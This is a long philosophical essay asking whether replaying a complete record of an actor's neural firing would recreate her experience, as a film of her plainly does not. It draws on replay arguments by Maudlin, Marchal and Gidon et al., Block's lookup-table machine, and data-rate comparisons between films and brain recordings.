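# Can playing a recording make a mind? The film of an actor and the record of every neuron firing

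## Two recordings and two questions

Since the 1980s, philosophers have used thought experiments to argue about whether playing back a record of a brain's activity would bring back the experience that went with it. Neuroscientists have joined them more recently, since laboratories now routinely record the signals of single nerve cells and make the cells produce those signals on command. An ordinary film is a good place to begin, because it is also a record of a person and almost nobody thinks a film has experiences.

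Suppose an actor plays a five-minute scene. A camera records her face, her voice and the cup she picks up. At the same time, an instrument that nobody can yet build records when each neuron (nerve cell) in her brain fires. This neural recording is essentially a very long list of times, one for every firing. Years later, somebody plays both the film and the neural recording.

Two claims are at issue:

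1. Playing the film does not instantiate the actor's consciousness, that is, does not make it actually occur.
2. Playing the neural recording does not instantiate it either.

"The actor's consciousness" means the experience she had during the scene, including the heat of the lamps, the weight of the cup and perhaps some boredom. Nobody doubts that she had it then. Both claims are about whether it occurs again during playback, and a person can accept the first and reject the second. How much a viewer could learn from a recording is a separate question. A skilled analyst might infer her boredom from the list of firing times, but that would not settle whether anyone was bored while the list was playing.

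Most people accept the first claim at once. The camera recorded light and sound that had left the actor's body, but not whatever in her brain produced the experience. The neural recording is harder to dismiss because it contains the activity that many neuroscientists think produces experience. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, describe a participant who sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while an apparatus records all her neurons and later forces them to fire in the same pattern. If she has no experience the second time, then the same firing has occurred once with experience and once without it, so something besides firing must matter. If she does have the experience, it is hard to say why she should lose it when a surgeon separates the neurons, since the apparatus would still make each one fire at the same times.

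Asking her would not help, because the recording drives the neurons that move her finger, so she presses the button during the replay too. The blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?* (2022) points out that reports, behaviour and brain scans would all come from the recording, and that she would remember nothing of the episode afterwards. The neural recording would also be much bigger than the film, and its size may be part of why some people hesitate.

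### The terms

In this debate, consciousness means having experience. A dentist can see a decayed tooth, but only the patient feels the ache. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to have that ache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) separates this sense from other meanings of the word, such as being awake, being aware of oneself, and having information available to guide what one does. The experience need not be a sensation. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989), which contains one of the main replay arguments, counts tickles and pains but also what it is like to ponder the fact that ice is made of water. Gidon and his co-authors prefer to point to consciousness, without defining it, as the experience of ourselves and our surroundings that fades in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

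To instantiate something is to make it occur, as opposed to depicting or describing it. A lit match instantiates a fire, while a photograph of a fire only depicts one and gives off no heat.

Supervenience is a relation of dependence. A supervenes on B when A cannot differ without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies a painting down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the molecules. But it sells for much less, so its price does not supervene on them.

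The replay arguments rely heavily on this idea as applied to minds. Physical supervenience, in Maudlin's version, is the claim that two physical systems engaged in precisely the same physical activity over some period support the same consciousness, if any, over that period. The claim is not true by definition, and Maudlin offers evidence for it: stimulating certain areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the moment of stimulation, and scalp recordings show that types of mental activity accompany types of brain activity. Replay challenges the claim because it can produce the same activity again by different means.

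Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 17 to 25 despite their physical differences, and a computationalist thinks that a brain and a suitable machine could have the same experience in the same way. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) explains the view with a story from Bruno Marchal, who devised another of the replay arguments. A patient has terminal brain cancer, and the doctor offers to replace the brain with a computer whose program starts from the connection strengths in the old one. If the patient doesn't expect to survive this, the doctor offers a copy of every atom, and then of every elementary particle. A patient who expects to survive any of these replacements is a computationalist.

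Most recent authors use "computational functionalism" for much the same position. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital minds, calls it a popular view and defines it as the thesis that computational organisation determines consciousness. Plain functionalism is broader, because it ties mental states to how a system is organised without requiring that the organisation be a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in the literature to treating the two as the same.

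The last term is counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had things been different. For example, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match that nobody ever strikes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). Standish gives a computing example. One program combines two stored values with "and", which gives true only if both are true. Another uses "or", which gives true if at least one is. When both values happen to be true, the two programs pass through identical states and give identical results. They differ only in what they would have done with other values. In the literature, counterfactual correctness means that a system would give the right next state in the cases that never arise.

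This bears directly on computationalism. As Maudlin states the view, for each kind of experience there is a program, an input and a sequence of machine states such that any machine going through that sequence in accordance with the program has the experience while it does so. A machine driven by a recording goes through the sequence, but it is much less clear whether it does so in accordance with the program.

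### What it is for a neuron to fire

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, the voltage jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse is called an action potential, and a neuron fires when it produces one. The pulse travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next neuron more likely or less likely to fire. Because a neuron either fires or does not, a list of the times it fired captures most of what it passes on to other neurons.

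Gidon and colleagues describe action potentials as the brain's main signalling mechanism and, on current understanding, the basis of neural computation. Some of the evidence comes from devices that decode neural firing to steer artificial limbs. Cases where researchers produce the firing themselves are more telling for this report's question. Electrodes in the visual cortex let blind patients see shapes, and stimulation there can also produce colours. In animals, reactivating the cells that were active during an event can evoke the memory of it.

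These results show that making some neurons fire can cause an experience in a brain that is otherwise working as usual. They do not show that firing would be enough by itself, since in every case the stimulated cells then affected billions of others (in a mouse, millions) in the normal way. Gidon and his co-authors set out to challenge the idea that firing matters most, and they list other processes that might matter: smaller changes in voltage, the concentration of calcium inside cells, the release of chemicals at synapses, and activity in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Anyone who thinks that one of these is essential can add it to the recording, but the second claim is then as hard to judge as before.

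### Recording, replay and simulation

A recording stores what happened. A replay repeats the recorded sequence, and the record determines what comes next. A simulation runs a model that computes each state from the one before, and it would respond differently to different input.

The printed moves of an old chess game are a recording, and someone who moves the pieces while reading from the page is giving a replay. A chess program that happens to play the same moves is doing something different, though a spectator could not tell by watching the board. If the opponent makes a new move, the program responds to it, while the person reading from the page carries on with moves that no longer make sense.

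Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, ran a replay of this kind on a computer, in a model visual system with five cortical neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and played it back into the same five cells. All five then fired as they had for green, even when the light was red. The researchers define computation as a process in which inputs trigger changes of state according to rules, leading to an output. By that definition, little of the original computation was left, because the replay produced the same fixed sequence whatever the input.

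A related distinction concerns what someone could build from the stored information. In *The MGA revisited* (LizR, 2015), a thread about Marchal's argument on an online discussion group called the Everything List, Bruce Kellett separated two things on 26 March that the other contributors had been treating together. The first is a full description of a brain, of the sort the doctor in Marchal's story would need. An engineer could use it to build a working model in any medium, even a system of billiard balls, and the model would go on thinking after it was switched on. The description itself is static, and Kellett did not consider it conscious. The second is a record of which neurons were active over one stretch of time, which connections were used, and in what order. It covers only that stretch and lacks the information needed to continue past the end.

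The actor's neural recording is of the second sort and contains only her five minutes. Building a working model of a brain requires much more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a procedure in which researchers record from the living animal, then map the wiring of the preserved brain and fit a computational model to both. One test of the model is whether it predicts neural activity that the researchers withheld while building it. A replay could not make such predictions because it contains no activity from outside the recorded period.

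Kellett agreed that a replay is not a simulation in the normal sense, but he thought that if the same physical activity occurs, the same experience occurs. He thought the aim was only to reproduce a conscious moment, not a person who could go on living. He was answering Marchal, who had written that a film of a brain is a sequence of descriptions of states, with no rule leading from one to the next. Marchal thought that part of what makes someone the person they are is that they would have acted differently if the input had changed, and the film lacks this. Kellett and Marchal agreed about what the recording contains, so more detail about it would not have settled their dispute.

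### Four ways to play a neural recording

"Playing" a neural recording can mean at least four different arrangements, whereas the meaning of playing a film is fairly clear. A person's judgment of the second claim may depend on which arrangement they imagine.

The recording may sit in storage, as a pattern of charges on a chip. This is not playing, but it belongs on the list because one line of argument starts from a moving record and ends with a motionless one. Physical supervenience gives no reason to expect experience here, because a chip on a shelf is not doing what the actor's brain did.

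Someone could show the recording on a screen, with a point of light for each neuron that flashes whenever the neuron fired. The display would be much like a film, but of her brain instead of her face. No light would affect any other, and a viewer without the key could not tell which neuron each light stood for. Marchal's argument uses a film of an artificial network, which he first projects back onto the network itself.

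A machine may be driven through the recorded states. In the clearest case, a computer once ran a simulation of the actor's brain, and an engineer saved the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on, at every step. The engineer now sets the registers from that file, one step after another. Standish holds that the playback would be physically indistinguishable from the original run, and Maudlin's imagined machine, Olympia, works along similar lines. But the playback matches the computer's earlier activity, not the brain's, so someone who doubts that the simulation was ever conscious has no reason to think the replay might be.

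Finally, an experimenter may force living neurons to fire as recorded. Gidon and colleagues describe this case and use digestion to contrast it with simulation. John Searle, a critic of computationalism, remarked that running a program that simulates digestion will not digest a pizza. Replaying the recorded muscle contractions and enzyme secretions in a real stomach would digest one. So a replay in living tissue may do things that a simulation cannot, even though only the simulation can respond to something new.

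Physical supervenience makes experience hardest to deny in this last arrangement, because the actor's own cells fire just as they did during the scene. The difference is that an electrode now causes each firing, instead of other neurons. A computationalist who insists on counterfactual correctness could deny experience in all four cases. On Searle's view, the forced neurons might still support experience if whatever gives living tissue its power to produce it is still at work in them, but the file, the lights and the driven computer would not.

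## Why a film of an actor seems to have no mind

People who agree that a film has no experiences may still have different reasons for thinking so. Four are common:

1. The camera recorded only the outside of the actor, and her mind was not there to be filmed.
2. A film cannot respond to anything.
3. The patches of light on the screen do not act on one another.
4. A film depicts a person, and a depiction need not have the properties of the thing it depicts.

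With an ordinary film all four point the same way, so nobody has to choose between them. They come apart when the recording changes.

### The outside of a person

Suppose the actor weeps in a scene that calls for grief, but she is really bored. If playing the film produced a mind, it is unclear whether it would be the actor's bored mind or the character's grieving one. Her face could have looked the same if she had been grieving, so nothing in the film favours either answer.

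Philosophers have used similar cases against behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Ned Block reviews the best known in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. We can also imagine perfect pretenders, who show every sign of pain but feel none. Such cases are possible because behaviour depends on several mental states at once. A person in pain with ordinary motives will wince, and so will a person who feels no pain but badly wants to seem in pain. Putnam's cases concern everything a person is disposed to do, whereas the film records only how one woman looked and sounded for five minutes.

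However, this argument shows only that the film does not determine which experience the actor had. Someone could accept that and still believe that playing the film produces some experience. Almost nobody believes this, so people must also be relying on something else.

An X-ray film of the actor would show her jaw moving inside her head, but nobody thinks it would be closer to having a mind. The argument depends on the recording having missed whatever produced her experience, and a picture of her bones misses that as completely as a picture of her face. The display with one point of light for each neuron does not miss it, at least if firing is what matters. Yet most people would probably say that the flashing lights feel nothing either, and their reason can't be that the recording left out her brain activity.

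### Talking to James Bond

On 26 March 2015, Bruno Marchal wrote in the Everything List thread that in films we see only a "zombie", and that anyone can check this by trying to talk with James Bond through the screen. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. Bond on film does not meet even this definition, because he carries on with the scene whatever the audience says. Marchal also suggested giving Bond the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which.

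Later that day Marchal returned to his story of the doctor who replaces brains with computers. This time the doctor offers a recording of all your future experience, supplied by a time-travelling alien. Marchal guessed that his correspondent would refuse, since a recording has no input or output. He took this lack of response as a sign that the film carries out no computation.

But outward response cannot be necessary for experience, because a patient whose muscles no longer work may be fully conscious. Philosophers often discuss a brain in a vat, which has no body and receives artificial signals through its nerves. In *Philosophy by Democracy*, a poll at an institute of the US National Endowment for the Humanities, 26 people answered a question about how much of a normal person's experience such a brain would have. Nineteen chose "just about all", four "lots", two "some" and one "none".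 Block says that paralysed people and brains in vats keep the capacity to respond sensibly, which a film never had, but lack the means to use it.

The face on a live video call may have the same resolution as the film, but it answers questions and laughs at jokes. We think a mind is involved, but we place it at the other end of the line. Block says the same of a two-way radio, which normally gives sensible replies but is only a conduit for somebody else's intelligence. So even a screen that responds perfectly may have no mind of its own, and we have to ask what produces the responses.

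### Patches of light

In a film, an actor's hand closes round a cup and the cup rises. The file produces both the image of the hand and the image of the cup, so the first does not lift the second. If a viewer tapes over the hand on the screen, the cup still rises. On the set, holding the actor's wrist would have kept the cup on the table. Marchal compares the idea that a record is conscious to the belief that Donald Duck really breaks a glass when he sends a ball at it in a cartoon.

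Digital video is a partial exception, because one state of the picture helps to cause the next. To save space, most video formats store many frames as changes to other frames, so the player builds one frame out of another, and a damaged patch can smear across the frames that follow. Nobody thinks that compressing a film gives it the beginnings of a mind, so if causation among the parts matters, it must be a particular kind of causation. An obvious candidate is the kind among the neurons in the actor's brain, and some theories of consciousness require something like it.

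### Seeing the actor through the film

We seem to see people on a cinema screen, and the philosopher Kendall Walton thinks that we do. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), he argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that we see the photographed things through them, much as we see things through a telescope or in a mirror. On his view, when we look at old snapshots "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves".

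Cohen and Meskin's *Photographs Are Not Transparent* sets out Walton's reasons for thinking that we see things through photographs, then disagrees with him. His reasons are three features that photographs share with ordinary sight. A photograph depends on the scene, so if the actor had smiled, the picture would have been different. This dependence doesn't run through anyone's beliefs, whereas a painter's beliefs affect what goes on the canvas. And things we are likely to confuse in a photograph really do look alike.

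If Walton is right, the audience sees the actor herself as she was on the day of filming, and the mind they are aware of is the one she had then. There is no second woman in the cinema who might be having experiences, just as there is no second woman behind a mirror. This would explain why the screen seems to have people on it and why nobody thinks that showing the film creates anyone.

Cohen and Meskin object that seeing something requires a visual process that reliably carries information about where the thing is in relation to the viewer. Mirrors and telescopes meet this condition, but photographs, film and video do not. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll had earlier set a stricter condition, that the viewer know or judge roughly where the thing is. Walton replied that someone can see a carnation through a long series of mirrors without any idea which direction it is in. Cohen and Meskin's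 condition avoids this counterexample because it applies to the visual process rather than the viewer's beliefs. Moon (2018), in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, requires literal seeing to happen in real time, which a live video call could satisfy but a film could not. Under any of these conditions, someone watching a film sees a picture of the actor rather than the actor herself, and the picture can show her thinking without itself thinking.

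Walton's account fits the neural recording less well. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, he discusses Edwin Martin's objection about seismograms, the traces that an earthquake recorder draws. An earthquake causes its seismogram just as mechanically as a face causes a photograph, but we do not see the earthquake through the seismogram. A list of firing times is much more like a seismogram than a snapshot. Nobody who read it would see the actor, so we can't answer the question about her mind by saying that we are only seeing her as she was in the past.

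A depiction sometimes has what it depicts, though it need not. A painting of a canvas is itself a canvas. When someone plays a record of a violin sonata, the sonata sounds again, although nobody in the room is moving a bow. A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022) made a similar comparison, asking whether playing a record of someone playing music is the playing of music. To know whether playback could instantiate a mind, we would have to know whether experience is more like the sound or more like the bowing. We can ignore that question for the film, because the screen reproduces nothing that went on in the actor's brain.

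### A film that answers every question

An interactive film stops at certain points and lets the viewer choose what happens next. Ten choices between two options give 1,024 routes through the story. Suppose instead that the viewer could say anything, and that the actor had recorded a reply to every possible remark and to every remark that could follow. The film would then respond to whatever anyone said to it.

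Block described a typed version of such a machine. Only a finite number of strings of sentences can fit into an hour of typing. A very large team of programmers lists them and keeps those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. They might model the replies on Block's Aunt Bertha to give them a definite personality. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. In a second version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) adds that each reply needs a list of times for typing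 its characters. Otherwise the judge would notice that Aunt Bertha divides 40,803 by 203 as fast as she adds 347 to 702.

The number of stored conversations grows very quickly. Block starts from George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An exchange of four sentences, two from each side, then has up to

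(10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰

possible strings, which is more than the number of atoms in the Sun. The tree needs far fewer, because only the judge's sentences multiply. Two of them give 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ conversations, which would still weigh about twenty tonnes if each took up a single carbon atom. For a one-hour test with 100 sentences, Block's figure is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, so his argument is not directly about experience. He extends it from typing to behaviour in general. If sense organs register only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a given time, as a camera with a fixed number of dots does, programmers could in principle catalogue those inputs too and build a robot that acts like a person in every situation. McLaughlin and Rose, in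 *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, use "nomological behaviorism" for the view that, by the laws of nature, a robot with exactly the same dispositions to behave as a conscious being would share its conscious states. On that view, Block's robot would be conscious if the laws of nature allowed anyone to build it. Many people find this very hard to believe of a device that only looks things up. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* compares such a lookup table to a set of switched tracks along which balls roll from a stack into a trough.

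One reply is that the machine is far too big to exist. Block answers that it needs only to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. Daniel Dennett suggested to him that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in searching. Block regards this as a concession, and he seems right, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. But the machine's size is still a reason to be careful with our intuitions about it, because nobody can picture 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of anything, and people may be imagining something the size of a filing cabinet instead.

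Ben-Yami (2005) argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is not a case of perfect responsiveness without a mind. Block considers one possible weakness in the machine's behaviour, that with old recordings it could not discuss the latest news. He points out that an intelligent person back from twenty-five years on a desert island couldn't either.

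McDermott grants that almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with its conclusion, but he thinks they focus on the simple program that searches the table when they should consider the table as a whole. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Standard methods for speeding up programs could automatically turn it, step by step, into a lookup table with the same responses, so no programmers would have to think up Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program, or at least that we cannot dismiss the possibility.

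This is a good answer to the idea that a table must get its intelligence from a team of writers, but it is less convincing about experience. Converting a program into a table preserves its responses but discards the steps that led to them, and experience may depend on those steps. McDermott himself assumes only a model that accounts for the mind's properties other than experience.

Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's play echoes their intelligence and is no evidence of his own. A film echoes the actor in a similar way. But Block says in a note that his machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it is an echo. It would be just as stupid if it had come about through a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. On this account, being a copy doesn't count against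 a recording, and we have to look at what happens in the machine when it plays.

Block's machine responds to everything, yet he judges that it has no mind. If he is right, the film must lack something besides the ability to respond, though a mind may need that ability too.

### Asking people

Nobody seems to have surveyed people about the film, probably because the answer looks too obvious. But in 2022 Anna Schapiro, a cognitive neuroscientist, informally polled her Twitter followers on a series of cases about replaying brain activity, and SelfAwarePatterns reported the results. In the scenario, scientists record every neuron in your brain for 30 seconds while you wave to yourself in a mirror, then make the same neurons fire in the same order. Schapiro asked whether you would see yourself waving again, allowing that the experience might be similar rather than identical.

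| What happens during the replay | Share who thought you would still see yourself waving |
|---|---|
| The neurons stay in place, with working synapses | 70% |
| Drugs or other means block every synapse | 28% |
| Laboratories around the world each hold some of the neurons | 24% |
| The laboratories also get the order of firing wrong | 11% |

The post does not give the number of voters, and a neuroscientist's followers are not a representative sample of the public. Still, most voters attributed a mind to the replay, which almost nobody does with the film. Support then fell by 42 percentage points when the synapses stopped working, but by only 4 when the neurons were thousands of miles apart. Many voters apparently thought that the neurons had to be able to affect one another.

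It is less clear that the voters drew the line in the right place. In the version Gidon and colleagues describe, the apparatus overrides every other influence on a neuron's voltage, so the neurons have stopped making one another fire before anyone blocks a synapse. Some voters may not have noticed this, and others may have pictured the brain's ordinary activity continuing alongside the replay, as the blogger did when he thought some consciousness might survive while the synapses worked.

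### Which reasons apply to a neural recording

- The objection that the camera recorded only the outside largely lapses. The neural recording contains the firing itself, and researchers could add anything else in the brain that turned out to matter.
- The objection that a film cannot respond remains, because the replay runs the same way whatever the participant is looking at.
- The objection about the patches of light remains too. The pulse still runs down each neuron's axon during the replay, but it makes no difference to whether the next neuron fires.
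- Whether the playback merely depicts a mind is in dispute, and the answer may vary with the way of playing it. Lights on a screen depict firing. Living neurons under the control of an electrode really fire. Gidon and colleagues add the heart to their comparison with the stomach: replaying the activity of its cells would pump real blood, even if the cells no longer influenced one another, and they ask why a brain should be different. Someone who thinks that experience consists in neurons affecting one another has an answer, because pumping needs only the right movements in the right order.

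## How much data a film and a neural recording hold

None of the four reasons for denying experience to a film involves how much data the film holds. But the neural recording would be thousands of times larger, and some people may feel that such a difference must matter. The recording's exact size depends on what it contains and how efficiently the file stores it.

### The film

The Digital Cinema System Specification, the standard for digital cinemas, limits the compressed picture to 250 megabits per second (a megabit is a million bits). At that rate, the actor's five-minute scene takes about 9.4 gigabytes, and the sound adds a few per cent.

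The uncompressed picture is much larger. A 4K cinema frame has 4,096 × 2,160 points, each with three colour values of 12 bits, and 24 frames pass every second:

4,096 × 2,160 × 36 × 24 ≈ 7.6 billion bits per second

So a film at the maximum data rate takes up about a thirtieth of its original size. The cinema's equipment restores the full picture before it reaches the screen.

### The brain

For a neural recording the sum is

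neurons × samples per second × bits per sample = bits per second

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A pulse lasts roughly a millisecond, so with 1,000 samples a second a neuron can hardly fire twice in the same sample. Finer timing may not be needed either. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature with a precision of one millisecond. One bit per sample is enough, 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it did not:

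86 billion × 1,000 × 1 = 86 trillion bits per second

That is 86 terabits per second, about 340,000 times the film's rate. Five minutes would fill some 160 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

Nearly all of those bits are zeros, however. Suppose that each neuron fires once a second on average. Picking out one millisecond from a thousand takes about 10 bits, and a little more is needed because the number of firings varies. If p is the probability of firing in any one millisecond, the shortest possible code uses on average

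H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits for that millisecond. With p = 0.001 this comes to 0.0114, or about 11 bits per neuron per second. The whole brain then needs roughly 1 terabit per second, about 4,000 times the film's rate. Zheng and Meister give a few firings per second as typical for neurons in the mammalian cortex. At three per second, the total would be about 2.5 terabits.

The figure of 340,000 is misleading because it compares a compressed film with a raw neural recording. The neural recording is about 11,000 times larger than the film if both are raw, and about 4,000 times larger if both are compressed.

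The neural recording might hold even less. Neuroscientists estimate how much a neuron conveys by repeating the same stimulus many times and treating the variation in its response as noise. Zheng and Meister say that, by this method, each firing carries about 2 bits. If every neuron fired once per second, together they would convey 172 gigabits per second, about 700 times the film's rate. Nobody knows whether the actor's experience depended on the exact firing times or only on the part of them that this method counts as signal.

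Recording more than the firing times takes more data. Gidon and colleagues imagine an apparatus that makes each neuron follow a recorded voltage. Reading each neuron's voltage 30,000 times a second, at 12 bits per reading, would produce 31 quadrillion bits per second for all 86 billion neurons before compression. A recording could instead combine the firing times with the responses of the synapses, which Zheng and Meister count at about 100 trillion. A synapse does not release its chemicals every time a pulse reaches it. If one pulse reaches each synapse every second, and one bit records whether the synapse responded, this adds 100 terabits per second to the data for the firing times.

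| What the file holds | Bits per second | Multiple of the compressed film |
|---|---|---|
| Film, compressed | 250 million | 1 |
| Film, uncompressed 4K | 7.6 billion | 31 |
| Firing times, compressed | 1 trillion | 4,000 |
| Firing, one bit per neuron per millisecond | 86 trillion | 340,000 |
| Responses of every synapse | 100 trillion | 400,000 |
| Voltage of every neuron, uncompressed | 31 quadrillion | 120 million |

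### What laboratories can record

Nobody can yet make any of these recordings of a human brain. Gidon and colleagues reported in 2022 that the electrode array with the most channels, a system called Argo, had 65,536. They thought it impossible to say whether recording a whole brain would ever be feasible. Even if every channel picked up exactly one neuron, which doesn't happen in practice, recording a human brain would take about 1.3 million arrays the size of Argo.

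Each of the 65,536 channels in an array of that size takes 30,000 readings of 12 bits every second. Together they already produce about 24 gigabits per second, nearly 100 times the film's rate. Most of this data is the electrical background between firings.

Microscopes can record more cells, but more slowly. They detect molecules that glow when calcium enters a firing neuron. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can image nearly all of the about 100,000 neurons in a larva's brain. In mice, they have recorded about a million cortical neurons at once. But recordings on this scale usually capture the whole volume only a few times per second, and the glow lasts much longer than the electrical pulse, so they do not give exact firing times.

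### The argument from richness

Our confidence that playing a recording creates no mind comes from films, photographs and recorded music. Someone could object that these all hold little data, and that our judgement about them may not apply to a recording that holds thousands of times more.

This reply would apply to the commenter at SelfAwarePatterns who compared replayed brain activity to a record of someone playing music and therefore denied that most of the replay cases were conscious. A music CD plays at 1.4 megabits per second. Even after compression, the neural recording runs at about 700,000 times that rate.

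Russell Standish has a related doubt, although he does not put it in terms of data. He describes what Maudlin's machine Olympia does as utterly trivial, since it only reads each state from a recording. He then points out the unstated assumption that a machine so simple could not be conscious. In LizR's thread, on 23 March 2015, he wrote that Bruno Marchal's argument works only if conscious recordings are absurd. He considered this a serious flaw in the argument, and had no opinion on whether they are absurd. In a later message, which Marchal (2015) quoted in a reply, Standish agreed with Bruce Kellett that a conscious film is not absurd at first sight.

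The player reads an entry and sets a state, and a bigger recording only makes it do this more often. A defender of richness could say that Olympia seems too simple because people think about the machine and forget the recording, which holds the whole course of a brain's activity. But it is not obvious how this helps, because the player's job gets no harder.

Another exchange in LizR's thread shows how strongly scale can affect these judgements. Terren Suydam imagined simulating a brain on an enormous computer made of mechanical switches and ping-pong balls. Stathis Papaioannou replied that a ping-pong mind is no more absurd than a mind made of "little bags of water", meaning cells. Suydam still found consciousness harder to accept in a machine that people can watch working than in a brain or a chip, whose workings are too small and fast to see. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated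 Consciousness* (2026) makes a point like Papaioannou's, that if a bizarre system meets the conditions of the correct theory of consciousness, its strangeness is no argument against its being conscious.

So the argument from richness gives us some reason to be less sure when we move from the film to the neural recording, but no reason to think that the neural recording creates a mind. Some of the reasons for the original judgement also don't depend on how much data the film holds. The patches of light on a screen do not act on one another, and the film does not respond to the audience.

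### Whether the rate itself could matter

Random noise is a counterexample to the stronger claim that a high enough data rate helps to produce experience, because a generator of random bits can run at 86 terabits per second or any other rate. Noise also can't be compressed, so in the technical sense it holds far more information than the neural recording. A defender of the claim would probably answer that the bits must have the right pattern. That is sensible, but it means that the pattern helps to produce experience, and the rate only limits how much pattern a file can hold.

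Noise could also match the neural recording exactly, but for one second of raw recording the odds are one in 2 to the power of 86 trillion. Standish raised a case like this in the message that Marchal quoted. He does not think that replaying a recording creates another conscious moment, since the moment already belongs to the original process. But he was unsure what to say if random motions of molecules produced the recording and there had never been an original, and he thought intuition had "simply run dry" at that point. His puzzle is about where the recording came from, which does not affect the number of bits in it.

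Films can also match the data rate of the raw neural recording. A building with 340,000 cinemas, each showing a different film, would play as many bits per second. A single camera could reach the same rate by recording the actor at about 590 times as many points in each direction. If the frame covered two metres of the set, neighbouring points would be less than a thousandth of a millimetre apart. The film would show individual skin cells but contain no record of what happened in her brain.

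A recording of a small brain can hold less data per second than a film. A larval zebrafish has 100,000 neurons, and recording one bit per millisecond for each takes 100 megabits per second, less than half the film's rate. It is uncertain whether so young a fish feels anything, but if it does, whether replaying the recording would bring the feeling back is as hard a question as it was for the actor. For readers who doubt that the fish has experience, a mouse is another example. It has about 70 million neurons, and if each fires once per second, their firing times compress to about 0.8 gigabits per second. The uncompressed picture sent to a 4K cinema screen has nearly ten times that rate.

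Even within the human brain, the number of neurons in a region is a poor guide to how much that region contributes to experience. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. People born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement and often with speech, but they are clearly conscious. The cerebellum would take up most of a recording of every neuron, though it may contribute the least to experience.

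If we play the raw neural recording 340,000 times slower, its data rate matches the film's. One second of the actor's brain activity then takes about four days to play, and the whole scene takes more than three years. Kellett wrote in LizR's thread that only the states themselves matter to consciousness, not how fast they change. Computationalists generally have to agree about speed, since a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one. Suydam's ping-pong machine would be many orders of magnitude slower than today's computers.

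This test does not work for every way of playing the recording. Living neurons cannot stretch a one-millisecond pulse over several minutes, so someone who thinks that experience depends on the physical timing of living tissue can reject the slow version. But that objection is about the speed of processes in cells, which bits per second do not measure.

Slowing the playback doesn't change how much data each sample holds. A raw sample of the human brain holds 86 billion bits, while an uncompressed 4K frame holds about 320 million. Perhaps a conscious state has to hold many bits, but a sufficiently detailed picture of a brick wall would hold just as many as the brain sample, and each of the zebrafish's samples holds only 100,000.

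### Ten bits per second

If the amount of data were a good measure of a mind, we might expect the brain's data rate to be related to what a person does. Zheng and Meister, two Caltech biologists, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. They based this figure on earlier studies rather than experiments of their own, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

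Their basic method is to count the actions a person could have taken and treat unimportant variation as noise. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second. Other tasks in their review range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

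At 10 bits per second, everything the actor did in her five-minute scene comes to 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes. The film contains about 25 million times as many bits. The extra bits record creases in her sleeve, reflections on the cup and the grain of the wall behind her. A recording with a high data rate is detailed, but most of the detail may have nothing to do with anyone's mind.

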